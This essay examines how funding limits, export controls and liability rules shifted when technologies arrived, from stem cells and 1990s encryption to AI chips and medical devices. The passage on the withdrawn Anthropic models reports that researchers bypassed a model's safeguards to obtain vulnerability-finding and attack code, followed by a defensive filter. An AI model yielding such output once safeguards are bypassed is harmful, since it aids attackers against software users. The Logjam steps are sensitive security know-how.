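Suppose citations to the stem-cell papers grow 1.5-fold in the United States and threefold abroad, a ratio of 0.5. If citations to the other papers grow fourfold in the United States and 4.8-fold abroad, the ratio is 0.83. Dividing 0.5 by 0.83 gives 0.6, so American stem-cell research is 40% below the level expected from the other field.

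Furman and colleagues put the overall shortfall in American stem-cell papers at 35% to 40%. It was 59% in 2002 and 2003 but 29% from 2004 to 2007, and by the end of that period they could no longer detect one. They also found a 51% shortfall in 2001. The policy announced that August came too late to explain it, since papers take six months to a year to appear. They attribute it to uncertainty after the 2000 presidential election, but the 2001 shortfall could also mean that part of the later one had some other cause.

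The recovery was uneven. Researchers at the top 25 American universities had almost caught up soon after 2003, while those elsewhere had still not fully caught up by 2007. Harvard, for example, opened a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind only in 2001. State money arrived too late to start the recovery, because New Jersey, the first state to award research grants, did not do so until December 2005.

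By contrast, *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) counted papers over a longer period and found no significant effect on the total amount of American research. It also sorted other countries by whether their rules on embryonic stem cells were flexible or constrained.

| Share of papers | Human embryonic stem cells, 1999–2010 | Other stem cells, 1999–2010 | RNA interference, 1998–2010 |
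|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with flexible rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with constraints | 11% | 28% | 25% |
| Japan (one of the constrained countries) | 4% | 9% | 10% |

The findings of the two studies conflict less than they appear to. Vakili and colleagues also found an early lag, but they counted only 42 papers in the field's first five years, so a large early shortfall hardly affects a total of 1,847. They credit state funding with more of the later growth. States provided $250 million in 2007, and publications in states that had begun funding early then rose sharply relative to those in states that never did. Nearly 30% of the American papers had foreign co-authors.

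The funding limit thus delayed American work for a few years and moved some of it to richer universities, willing states and other countries. The constrained countries, many of which had made the research illegal, fell much further behind. Sandberg lists the American limits among the less successful attempts to restrain a technology. An earlier refusal to fund research on in vitro fertilisation had a similar outcome. Clinics continued with private money. Cook-Deegan reports that a congressional agency concluded in 1988 that the government had given up its most direct means of influencing them.

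### Did the limits hasten induced stem cells?

In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi of Kyoto University reset mouse skin cells to an embryo-like state by adding four genes. In November 2007 their team did the same with human cells. Like embryonic stem cells, these induced pluripotent stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body, but making them does not destroy an embryo, so they can serve as a substitute. Supporters of President Bush's limits on stem-cell funding said the policy had been right because it had encouraged scientists to find another method.

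Yamanaka did have an ethical motive. He has described looking at an embryo through a microscope at a friend's fertility clinic, thinking of his daughters, and deciding that there must be another way. But he chose this line of research when he set up his own laboratory around the beginning of 2000, well before the American announcement. He also had a scientific reason to think it would work, because the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1996 had shown that an egg could reset the nucleus of an adult cell. The remaining question was what in the egg was responsible.

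Japan's policies are more likely than America's to have influenced Yamanaka's work. From 2001, Japanese scientists who wanted to use human embryonic stem cells needed approval from both their institution and the ministry, which could take a long time. Japan's share of embryonic stem-cell papers was less than half its share in the other two fields, which suggests that such rules mattered. Japanese public grants also paid for much of Yamanaka's work. But his first success was in mice, where the rules on human embryos did not apply.

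The American limit might instead have influenced Yamanaka's rivals. Laboratories in the United States had reproduced the mouse result by June 2007. Thomson's team reported making human induced cells on the same day as Yamanaka's team, using a partly different set of genes, and a Harvard group followed within weeks. With so many capable teams working on the problem, human induced cells would probably have arrived within a few years even without Yamanaka, though his mouse experiment had shown the others that a handful of genes was enough.

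It is not known whether the funding limit drew those teams to the problem. Furman and colleagues did not use research on adult or animal cells as their main comparison because they thought embryonic stem-cell researchers could easily move into it. Moves like that could have brought a substitute forward. But their method tracks work that builds on older papers, and they acknowledge that it is very poor at detecting moves into entirely new fields. Thomson argued in the *Washington Post* in December 2007 that the breakthrough had come despite the restrictions, because both teams had depended on earlier research with embryonic cells. If so, the limit may have made the substitute more attractive while slowing some of the research the substitute depended on.

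Human embryonic stem cells were developed nine years before induced ones, and the funding limit announced in 2001 could not reverse that order. At most, it shortened the gap. Yamanaka would very probably have done the same work without the limit, so the argument that it shortened the gap depends on whether it led American teams to work on induced cells. Nobody has measured those teams' reasons. Embryonic research slowed for a while in the United States, but other countries made up part of the difference.

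### Pathogens and mirror-image bacteria

Governments have since paused funding for other dangerous research. In October 2014 the United States stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily transmitted between mammals. It ended the pause in December 2017, when it introduced a special review for such projects. In May 2025 a presidential order again suspended federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind until a new policy could replace the 2024 rules. Like the stem-cell limit, these pauses restricted public funding and left privately funded work largely alone. Unlike the 1974 pause, which was meant to last until a technology made the experiments safer, they were meant to last until there was a procedure for approving experiments.

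In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* called for restraint much further in advance. They were concerned about mirror-image bacteria, which they thought were at least a decade away and which some of them had previously worked toward building. Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and living things use only one form of each. A mirror-image bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. The scientists warned that immune systems might fail to recognise it and that the viruses which normally kill bacteria could not infect it, so it might spread through people, animals and plants.

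No company yet sells anything that depends on mirror-image bacteria, and researchers can still make individual mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs. Holding back therefore gives up less than it did for gene splicing in 1974, when laboratories were ready to begin. The scientists did not think weakened strains would be a sufficient safeguard, because somebody could later build a version without the weakness. They recommended that nobody create the bacteria, and that funders not support attempts to, unless strong new evidence shows that the bacteria would be safe.

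## Export controls on encryption, satellites and AI chips

An export control restricts only sales abroad, unlike a moratorium, which is meant to stop everyone. Its purpose is to give one country a technology before others, so it can succeed completely without changing which technology comes first. Any such change is a side effect. Sellers may design a weaker product that they can still export, as American software companies did in the 1990s, or foreign buyers may pay for a substitute, as happened with satellites. The controls on AI chips since 2022 have probably kept Chinese AI some months behind American AI and pushed part of the Chinese effort toward efficiency and domestic chips, though nobody has measured either effect well.

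### Encryption weak enough to export

In the early 1990s, American law classed strong encryption as a munition. A company could usually export software only if its secret keys were no longer than 40 bits and the public keys that protected them were no longer than 512 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and the 128-bit keys in the American version of Netscape's web browser had 2⁸⁸ times as many. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used idle computers to find a key from the export version in eight days.

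Netscape released its strong domestic version and its weak export version at the same time, so without the controls it would almost certainly have supplied strong encryption everywhere. The controls therefore put weak web encryption into wide use outside the United States before strong encryption. The delay lasted about five years, until the government allowed exports of mass-market products with keys of any length in January 2000. Most people used whatever encryption came with their browser, although determined foreign buyers had other sources. In 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

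The controls also slowed the spread of secure products within the United States. The National Research Council reported in 1996 that many companies disliked maintaining two versions of a product, which reduced the supply of strong encryption to Americans. But the controls presumably let American intelligence agencies read foreign messages they otherwise could not have read, though the number is not public.

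Some of the cost came much later. Websites and browsers kept the export-grade options so that they could still connect to old software, and in 2015 researchers published two ways to exploit them. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues described one, called Logjam, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015):

1. An attacker on the network alters the browser's opening message so that it requests export-grade encryption.
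2. The website replies with a 512-bit number. The browser accepts it, because nothing in the reply distinguishes export-grade encryption from the ordinary kind.
3. The attacker, who has already spent about a week on calculations for that number, works out the key in about a minute and can read the connection.

About 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable, fifteen years after the government had dropped the rule.

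### Satellites without American parts

In 1996 a Chinese rocket crashed with an American-built satellite aboard, and engineers from American companies helped review the failure. Members of Congress feared that the engineers' advice would also improve Chinese missiles. A new law put commercial communications satellites back on the munitions list from March 1999. A single listed American part made a whole foreign satellite subject to American export controls, so a cheap component could prevent a European manufacturer from using a Chinese rocket.

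The French company Alcatel, whose space business later became part of Thales Alenia Space, responded by offering satellites without listed American parts. A Chinese rocket launched one of them, Chinasat 6B, in 2007. American officials later concluded that some satellites sold as free of these parts did contain them.

American manufacturers' share of the commercial satellite market averaged 83% before the change and 50% afterwards, according to Ryan Zelnio's *The Effects of Export Control on the Space Industry* (2006). Industry groups blamed the controls, because foreign customers complained of delays and uncertainty over licences. But the telecommunications crash of 2001 had cut demand, and European manufacturers were becoming stronger anyway. The market is also so small that if customers order 20 large satellites in a year, the fall amounts to fewer than seven contracts. The timing fits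 the industry's explanation, but the figures cannot show how much of the fall the controls caused.

US export controls very probably led companies to develop satellites without American parts, since few customers would otherwise have paid for them. The controls mainly changed who supplied the parts. They did not change the order in which technologies arrived, because the new satellites did the same job as the old ones and came later. The controls did keep American-built satellites off Chinese rockets, and they stayed in place for China when the US government relaxed them for most other countries in 2014. Their effect on the overall pace of satellite technology is unknown. European firms spent money duplicating existing parts, but this also created a second source of supply.

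### What a cotton shortage did to invention

Market shares cannot show whether a loss of supply redirects invention. The clearest measurement comes from the American Civil War rather than an export control. Before 1861 the American South supplied about three-quarters of Britain's raw cotton. The war cut off most of this, and British mills turned to Indian cotton, which was dirtier, had shorter fibres and was harder to separate from its seeds.

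*Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (2015), by the economist Walker Hanlon, uses British patents to study the response. Patents rose sharply for machines that dealt with these difficulties by removing seeds, opening and cleaning the cotton, and combing out the fibres. Patents for other textile machinery did not rise in the same way, so a general burst of inventiveness is an unlikely explanation.

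It may seem odd that inventors worked on the plentiful cotton instead of finding ways to save the scarce kind. In the theory of directed technical change, the choice depends on how easily one input can replace the other. In a standard version of the theory,

relative research on the plentiful input ∝ (relative supply of that input)^(σ − 1),

where σ measures how readily buyers switch between the two inputs when their relative prices change. If σ is 3 and Indian cotton becomes twice as plentiful relative to American cotton, inventors do four times as much relative research on Indian cotton (2²). If σ is below 1, the exponent is negative and they concentrate on the scarce input. Indian and American cotton could replace each other fairly well. Hanlon also found that the price of Indian cotton first fell relative to American cotton and then recovered to its pre-war level while Indian cotton was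 still relatively plentiful. That is what one would expect if the new machines had made it more useful.

The shortage therefore brought forward machines for Indian cotton relative to other textile machines. Hanlon's comparison is good evidence of a change in direction, but it does not show how many years earlier the machines arrived or how much invention the war discouraged elsewhere. The shortage was also not a policy aimed at British industry, whereas a government that imposes an export control can tighten it when buyers find a substitute, as the United States has repeatedly done with chips.

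### The chip rules since October 2022

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, began requiring licences to sell advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them to China. BIS has changed the rules many times since.

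| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on chips that are both powerful and quick to exchange data with other chips |
| October 2023 | BIS drops the test of data exchange, so slower-connected chips also need licences |
| December 2024 | Limits on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and on more chipmaking equipment |
| January 2025 | A licensing system for the whole world, including some model weights; BIS drops it in May before enforcing it |
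| April 2025 | Licences for the H20, a weaker chip made for China; the government agrees to allow sales in July |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case approval for the H200, a much stronger chip |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips to Chinese companies, and licences for five more countries |

The rules rate a chip by its total processing performance, which is the number of operations it performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its rating is roughly 15,800, far above the main limit of 4,800. The limit affected what Nvidia designed, as earlier export limits had affected the design of encryption products. Nvidia's H20 has a rating of only about 2,400, but it has more memory than the original H100, which made it good at running trained models.

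The newest rule covers chips in data centres outside China that serve Chinese companies. According to BIS (2026), companies could use such data centres to get around the existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, from 19 November, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides companies based in China with computing power rated above 12 million, or about 760 H100s. The limit also applies to groups of linked data centres, and those already exceeding it for Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now also need licences.

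In September 2025 BIS began applying its controls on blacklisted companies to firms those companies own, but it suspended the change in November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027.

### Smuggled, rented and domestic chips

Chinese laboratories have had more computing power than one might expect from the rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the 2022 and 2023 controls relied on officials to know who used a chip after its sale, notice diversion through other countries, and prevent access through cloud services, but provided no way to do any of these.

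The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026, *No Red Flags*). If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly a million chips of the H100 generation. Part of the evidence comes from trade statistics. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so Taiwanese servers that reach China through other countries appear as trade between the two only in China's figures. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. Some of the rerouted servers are ordinary ones that anyone may sell to China, but those arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests that many contain AI chips. Nanos and colleagues put the value visible in public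 statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026. SemiAnalysis sells data on the chip supply, and its total depends partly on private sources, so the existence of large-scale smuggling is better established than its exact size.

Enforcement has been slow. In 2024, the Commerce and Justice Departments began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). The investigation was part of a wider inquiry into whether foreign companies were diverting chips to China.

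China's production of AI chips has grown from a low base. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 that year. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main model in 2026. The first figure is a rival government's estimate and the second is a company's plan, so neither is measured output, and neither accounts for the chips' quality. The equipment controls have kept Chinese factories from buying the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so they make chips with older methods at higher cost.

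### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into an index of model ability. American companies have made every top-ranked model on that index since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested by April 2026, was about eight months behind.

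CAISI's method treats models like students and test questions like exam questions. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and estimates both from the answers. The chance that a model answers correctly is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so on a question that DeepSeek V4 would get right half the time, GPT-5.5 would be right about 93% of the time.

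That seems hard to reconcile with Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which found a 2.7% gap between the best American and Chinese models (Caixin Global, 2026). The difference may be partly because some popular tests are now too easy to separate the best models. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 scored 96% or 97% on three mathematics competitions, within a few points of GPT-5.5. On a private programming test it scored 44%, against 78% for GPT-5.5. On the tests DeepSeek chose, its model appeared only about two months behind.

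More recent figures mostly concern open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese companies make the strongest ones. For each open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available proprietary model had first matched its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer gap in hacking for GLM-5.3, another Chinese model.

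| Source | Model or models compared with the leaders | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking only | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | about 3 months |

Each row of the table uses different tests or models, so the rows don't show a trend. All the dates for American abilities are also public release dates, although companies often have stronger models in private.

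A model that is only a few months behind overall can be much further behind on a particular task. British and American government testers examined an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. It scored 32.2% on a test of writing software exploits, while top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) adds that in 41 tasks it never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target. The best American models did so in an average of 20. Kimi K3 did succeed in one of ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network, compared with six or seven for the strongest American models. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so the results compare the models' abilities rather than what an ordinary customer could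 do with them.

### Slower, redirected or both

A short gap does not mean that the chip controls failed. Suppose American and Chinese laboratories know the same methods, and better chips, larger budgets and improved algorithms together multiply the effective computing power of each by ten every year. Then

years behind = log(American computing power ÷ Chinese computing power) ÷ log(10).

With a quarter of the computing power, Chinese laboratories would be about seven months behind, and with a tenth they would be a year behind. These figures are illustrative, but they show how a severe chip shortage can produce a lag of months when the whole field is moving fast. Algorithms also account for a large share of AI progress, and using an improved algorithm requires no chip licence, although finding one often requires experiments on chips.

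Chinese AI developers' own accounts give some support to the view that export controls slowed them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) argues that the controls made Chinese AI development more costly and uncertain, and that labs adjusted their work in response.

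DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had adapted to the 2022 export rule by slowing the connections between them. DeepSeek's engineers set aside part of each chip to manage communication and arranged the calculations so that chips could work while data was in transit. They would have had less reason to do this with full-speed connections. This is the best example of an export control redirecting research, because the engineering addressed the feature that the rule had restricted.

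Chinese laboratories do not have an overwhelming advantage in efficiency, which weakens critics' argument that the controls may have helped China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings article that makes this argument, on the ground that scarcity forces engineers to use computing power more efficiently. But every laboratory saves money by being efficient, whether or not its chips are scarce. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than a comparable small OpenAI model on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. Chinese laboratories also did not overtake their American rivals when they obtained more chips through smuggling and rental, as one would expect if scarcity had made them much better at using chips. American laboratories can copy published methods for saving computing power and apply them to larger stocks of chips.

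The case that the controls redirected China toward domestic chips is stronger, because they gave Huawei customers who would probably have preferred Nvidia. But China had been subsidising its chip industry since well before 2022, and in 2025 its regulators discouraged companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that the US allowed. The controls probably brought forward the wide use of Chinese AI chips, but they were not the only reason.

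The measured gaps don't show what would have happened without controls. Epoch AI's comparison starts after the first rule, so it includes no earlier gap, and no similar country faced the same market without restrictions. OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek of training on the answers of American models, which would narrow the gap regardless of chip supply. Evidence on how the controls affect exporters is also limited. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a Center for Strategic and International Studies study of thirty firms that found no harm to innovation, but another study warned that foreign customers would gradually design American parts out of their products, as satellite makers had.

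American AI models were already ahead of Chinese ones in 2022, so the controls did not create that lead. They have probably lengthened it and slowed Chinese progress, while speeding up work on efficient training and Chinese chips. Their effect on the pace of AI worldwide is unclear, because some of that work is useful to everyone.

A lead of three to eight months could still affect whether a defence arrives before an attack. If a model can find weaknesses in software, its makers can let defenders use it before others have an equivalent. That period ends when someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model. As *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) observes, chip controls may slow the training of later models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained.

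### The withdrawal of two American models

In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to AI models themselves. Anthropic had released two versions of a new model on 9 June: Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was for selected organisations working on cyberdefence. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both versions from everyone.

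Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to demonstrate an attack. Anthropic tested eight other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in showing that its model was not unusually dangerous, but if the tests were sound, the order could not have kept this ability from foreigners.

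Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. It therefore had a better safeguard at its second release than at its first, but Anthropic might well have added the filter without a shutdown. The order delayed wide use by less than three weeks and probably had a negligible effect on the overall pace of AI, although Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

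The order's legal basis was uncertain. The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). According to Harvard Law Review, the category that would have covered model weights belonged to the worldwide licensing system that BIS had dropped in May 2025. The order may still affect later releases more than it affected this one. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and an October 2026 article in *Lawfare* called the result a licensing system in practice. The Center for American Progress drew a similar conclusion about the government's "voluntary" arrangements for reviewing new models. Export controls usually determine which countries may have a product after a company has made it. A licensing system could also delay a model at home, which would let the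 government require a safeguard before the first release.

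## Liability rules for medical devices, vaccines and reactors

Unlike an export control, which blocks a sale in advance, liability lets a firm sell a product but makes it pay if the product hurts someone. That risk may lead firms to develop safer products first, and a law that limits what they pay may make a risky technology arrive sooner. Lawsuits and safety scares have changed what medical-device companies invent, but there is much less evidence that liability has changed which of two products came into use first.

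### When liability favours the safer product

A firm that expects lawsuits will subtract their likely cost from its earnings:

profit per unit = earnings before claims − chance of harm × damages.

Suppose a company can develop one of two devices. The riskier one earns $100 a unit before claims and injures one user in 1,000. The safer one earns $80 and injures one user in 10,000.

| Damages for each injury | Profit per unit, riskier device | Profit per unit, safer device | Company's best choice |
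|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $90 | $79 | riskier device |
| $50,000 | $50 | $75 | safer device |
| $1 million | −$900 | −$20 | neither |

The company switches to the safer device once damages pass about $22,000, and abandons both once damages pass $800,000. Liability can therefore change which device arrives first, but only when damages fall between those amounts.

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, found a similar pattern among American manufacturers. Low to moderate liability costs went with more product innovation, and very high costs with less. At the average level of liability costs, liability raised firms' research and development spending relative to the size of their business by 15%. But the study compared different firms over a short period in the 1980s, and firms that do a lot of research may face more lawsuits because their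 products are new. Viscusi (2012), in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, accepts that cause and effect are hard to separate in this comparison.

Viscusi argues that courts are harder on new risks than on familiar ones. In his 1999 experiment, judges preferred older products with well-known hazards to new products with uncertain risks, even when the new ones were safer on average. Such a bias would help older products keep their market lead over safer new ones.

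### How implant makers lost their suppliers

In the 1980s an American company called Vitek sold the leading artificial jaw joint. Surgeons began to find the joints breaking up inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied five cents' worth of polymer for each joint and could afford to pay. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the 651 lawsuits took ten years and cost it over $40 million, or about $25,000 for each of the 1,605 people involved.

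In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) studied what happened to other implants. DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants, as did several other large suppliers, some of which were facing lawsuits over silicone breast implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

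Galasso and Luo used difference-in-differences to compare American patents on implants with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants because their failures might have discouraged patients and inventors directly. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices. It fell more among American companies than among foreign ones, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. This suggests the loss of materials was an important cause, and not just a general fear of implants. The polymer suppliers' own inventions did not decline, since implants were a tiny part of their business.

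Because a patent doesn't show that a product came into use, Galasso and Luo also counted applications to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell new high-risk devices. Applications for implants fell by about half in their preferred estimate, although some other estimates were weaker. Fewer implants therefore seem to have reached patients as well.

In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protects suppliers from lawsuits if they play no part in designing or making the implant and their material is not defective. Implant patenting recovered within four or five years. The law probably helped, but implant makers had also been looking for other materials and offering suppliers better insurance. Implant patenting did not rise above its old level relative to other devices, which suggests that companies had abandoned some inventions rather than just postponed them.

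### Radiation scares and caps on damages

In October 2009 a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during CT scans. The *New York Times* published more than 20 articles on medical radiation over the next two years. Liability rules had not changed, but hospitals had a new reason to worry about injuring patients and being sued.

In *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, Galasso and Luo (2019) compared eight categories of patents for controlling or reducing radiation with 132 other categories for the same kinds of machine. After 2010, each safety category had about 1.8 more patents a year than the expected 1.6, an increase of about 110%. Part of this increase may have come from researchers switching to safety from other features of the same machines. Comparisons with other medical technologies gave smaller increases, of 36% to 87%.

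The scare seems to have affected products too. Applications to the FDA for new X-ray and CT equipment rose by about 30% relative to other devices, and the increase came mainly from applications that mentioned radiation dose.

One of the safety methods, iterative reconstruction, was as old as CT scanning. A scanner turns X-ray measurements into a picture, and the usual method needs a high dose to produce a clear one. Iterative reconstruction starts with a guess and corrects it repeatedly, which can reduce the dose by up to 90%. In the 1970s it took about 45 minutes to produce each slice of the picture, compared with 30 seconds for the usual method, so manufacturers shelved it. After the scare they invested heavily in it, and 52% of CT systems from after 2010 offered it. Much faster computers had also made it practical. The two largest manufacturers included it in products in 2010, so soon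 after the scare that they had probably started work earlier.

*Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2016) examined caps on damages for pain and suffering, which a number of American states adopted between 1985 and 2005. The caps reduced what doctors could lose in malpractice cases. Patenting of medical instruments fell by about 14% in states with caps, mostly after five years. The fall was larger in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopaedics, and small in dentistry and optics. Galasso and Luo argue that doctors who fear lawsuits buy devices that make accidents less likely, so a cap reduces demand for those devices. The study measured patents, so it doesn't show whether caps delayed the arrival of safer instruments in hospitals.

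### Why the results differ

More liability reduced invention in the implant study but seems to have encouraged it in the other two. The main difference is what those who could be sued were able to do to reduce the risk. A doctor can buy a safer instrument, and a scanner company can make a safer scanner. DuPont didn't design the jaw joints that used its material and couldn't make them safer, and it earned so little from them that the sensible response was to stop selling the material.

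Companies facing lawsuits over a product may delay selling improved versions, even when they can make them. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen of them faced mass lawsuits, with a total of 215,483 individual cases, according to Galasso and Luo's summary. While the lawsuits lasted, typically about seven years, a defendant was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new product in the affected category. Applications recovered about two years after the lawsuits ended. Companies may have waited because a plaintiff's lawyer can use a new design as evidence that the old one was defective.

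| What changed | Who faced the risk | Patents | Applications to sell products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits against implant suppliers | suppliers of materials | down 36% | down, perhaps by half |
| Radiation scare | hospitals and scanner makers | up about 110% for safety features | up about 30% |
| Caps on damages | doctors (less risk than before) | down about 14% | not measured |
| Mass lawsuits against device makers | device makers | no decline | down about 40% during the lawsuits |

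The last row shows that patents are an unreliable guide to when technologies arrive, because the companies kept inventing but held back new products for years. The devices they introduced during and after the lawsuits seem to have been safer, judging by injury reports and the subjects of their patents, although Galasso and Luo did not know how many people used each device.

### Limiting liability for reactors

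Governments can also limit liability to encourage a technology they want. In 1957 American insurers would cover a nuclear power station for up to only $60 million. A government study that year estimated that the worst accident it considered could cause $7 billion in property damage. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which required operators to buy as much insurance as private companies would sell. The government covered the next $500 million, and the act capped the industry's liability for an accident at the combined total of $560 million.

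Congress intended the Price-Anderson Act as temporary help for an "infant industry", the economist Anthony Heyes writes in *Regulation* (2002), and expected it to last ten years. It has since extended the Act to the end of 2065, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Reactor owners now insure one another. After a major accident, each could owe up to $158 million for every reactor it runs, plus a small surcharge. The industry's liability is still capped, and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that Congress would have to approve any payments above the cap.

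The value of this protection is very uncertain. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated it from the premiums operators paid to insure their remaining liability. Their estimates reached $33 million per reactor per year in 2001 dollars. In 1998 Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected an error in the method, which reduced the estimates to about a tenth of that. The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* instead used engineers' estimates of accident risks and put the value at about $600,000 a year, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new nuclear plant. But its worked example, a $500 billion accident three times in every 100 million years, comes to only $15,000 a year, so the published explanation is incomplete or contains an error.

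Heyes does not trust his own estimate either. The method assumes an insurer who knows the true odds of an accident and sets premiums accordingly, but he writes that "no such person exists".

A cap may also remove one reason to choose a safer reactor. Suppose two designs each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious accident every year, but the accident would cause $100 billion of damage with the first and $10 billion with the second. Under full liability, the expected cost to the operator is $1 million a year for the first design and $100,000 for the second. If the law caps liability at $10 billion, it is $100,000 for both. The operator would still lose its plant and its reputation in an accident, and regulators might require the safer design anyway.

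### Protecting vaccine makers

In the early 1980s many American parents sued over brain damage that they blamed on the whooping-cough part of the DTP vaccine, which also protects against diphtheria and tetanus. The Supreme Court later wrote that two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third estimated that its possible liability was 200 times its annual sales. When that company had production problems in 1984, the vaccine ran short.

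The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 restricted lawsuits against manufacturers and set up a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, to compensate injured people without requiring them to prove fault. Supply became steadier, although several childhood vaccines ran short again in 2001 for other reasons. Finkelstein linked the law, together with two other policies, to more clinical trials of vaccines.

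The 1986 law's effect on safer vaccines is harder to judge. Researchers had already developed a whooping-cough vaccine with fewer side effects, made from purified parts of the bacterium instead of whole cells. Japan began using it in 1981, after two deaths led the government to suspend the older vaccine temporarily. American regulators approved it for older children in 1991 and for infants in 1996. The lawsuits had given manufacturers a reason to replace the old vaccine. The law weakened that reason but also made staying in business less risky. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that the law bars claims that a manufacturer should have used a safer design. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that this left nobody to ensure that manufacturers kept up with scientific advances.

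### Effects on order and pace

CT scanning offers the best evidence of a change in order. Conventional image reconstruction came into wide use more than 30 years before the low-dose method, so the radiation scare could not change which came first. But the scare probably led manufacturers to work on reducing radiation ahead of other improvements. Safety patents rose while patents on other features stayed roughly level, and more products with dose controls reached the market. Nobody has estimated how many years earlier the low-dose method came into wide use as a result. The scare also increased the total number of new products, so the field seems to have sped up too.

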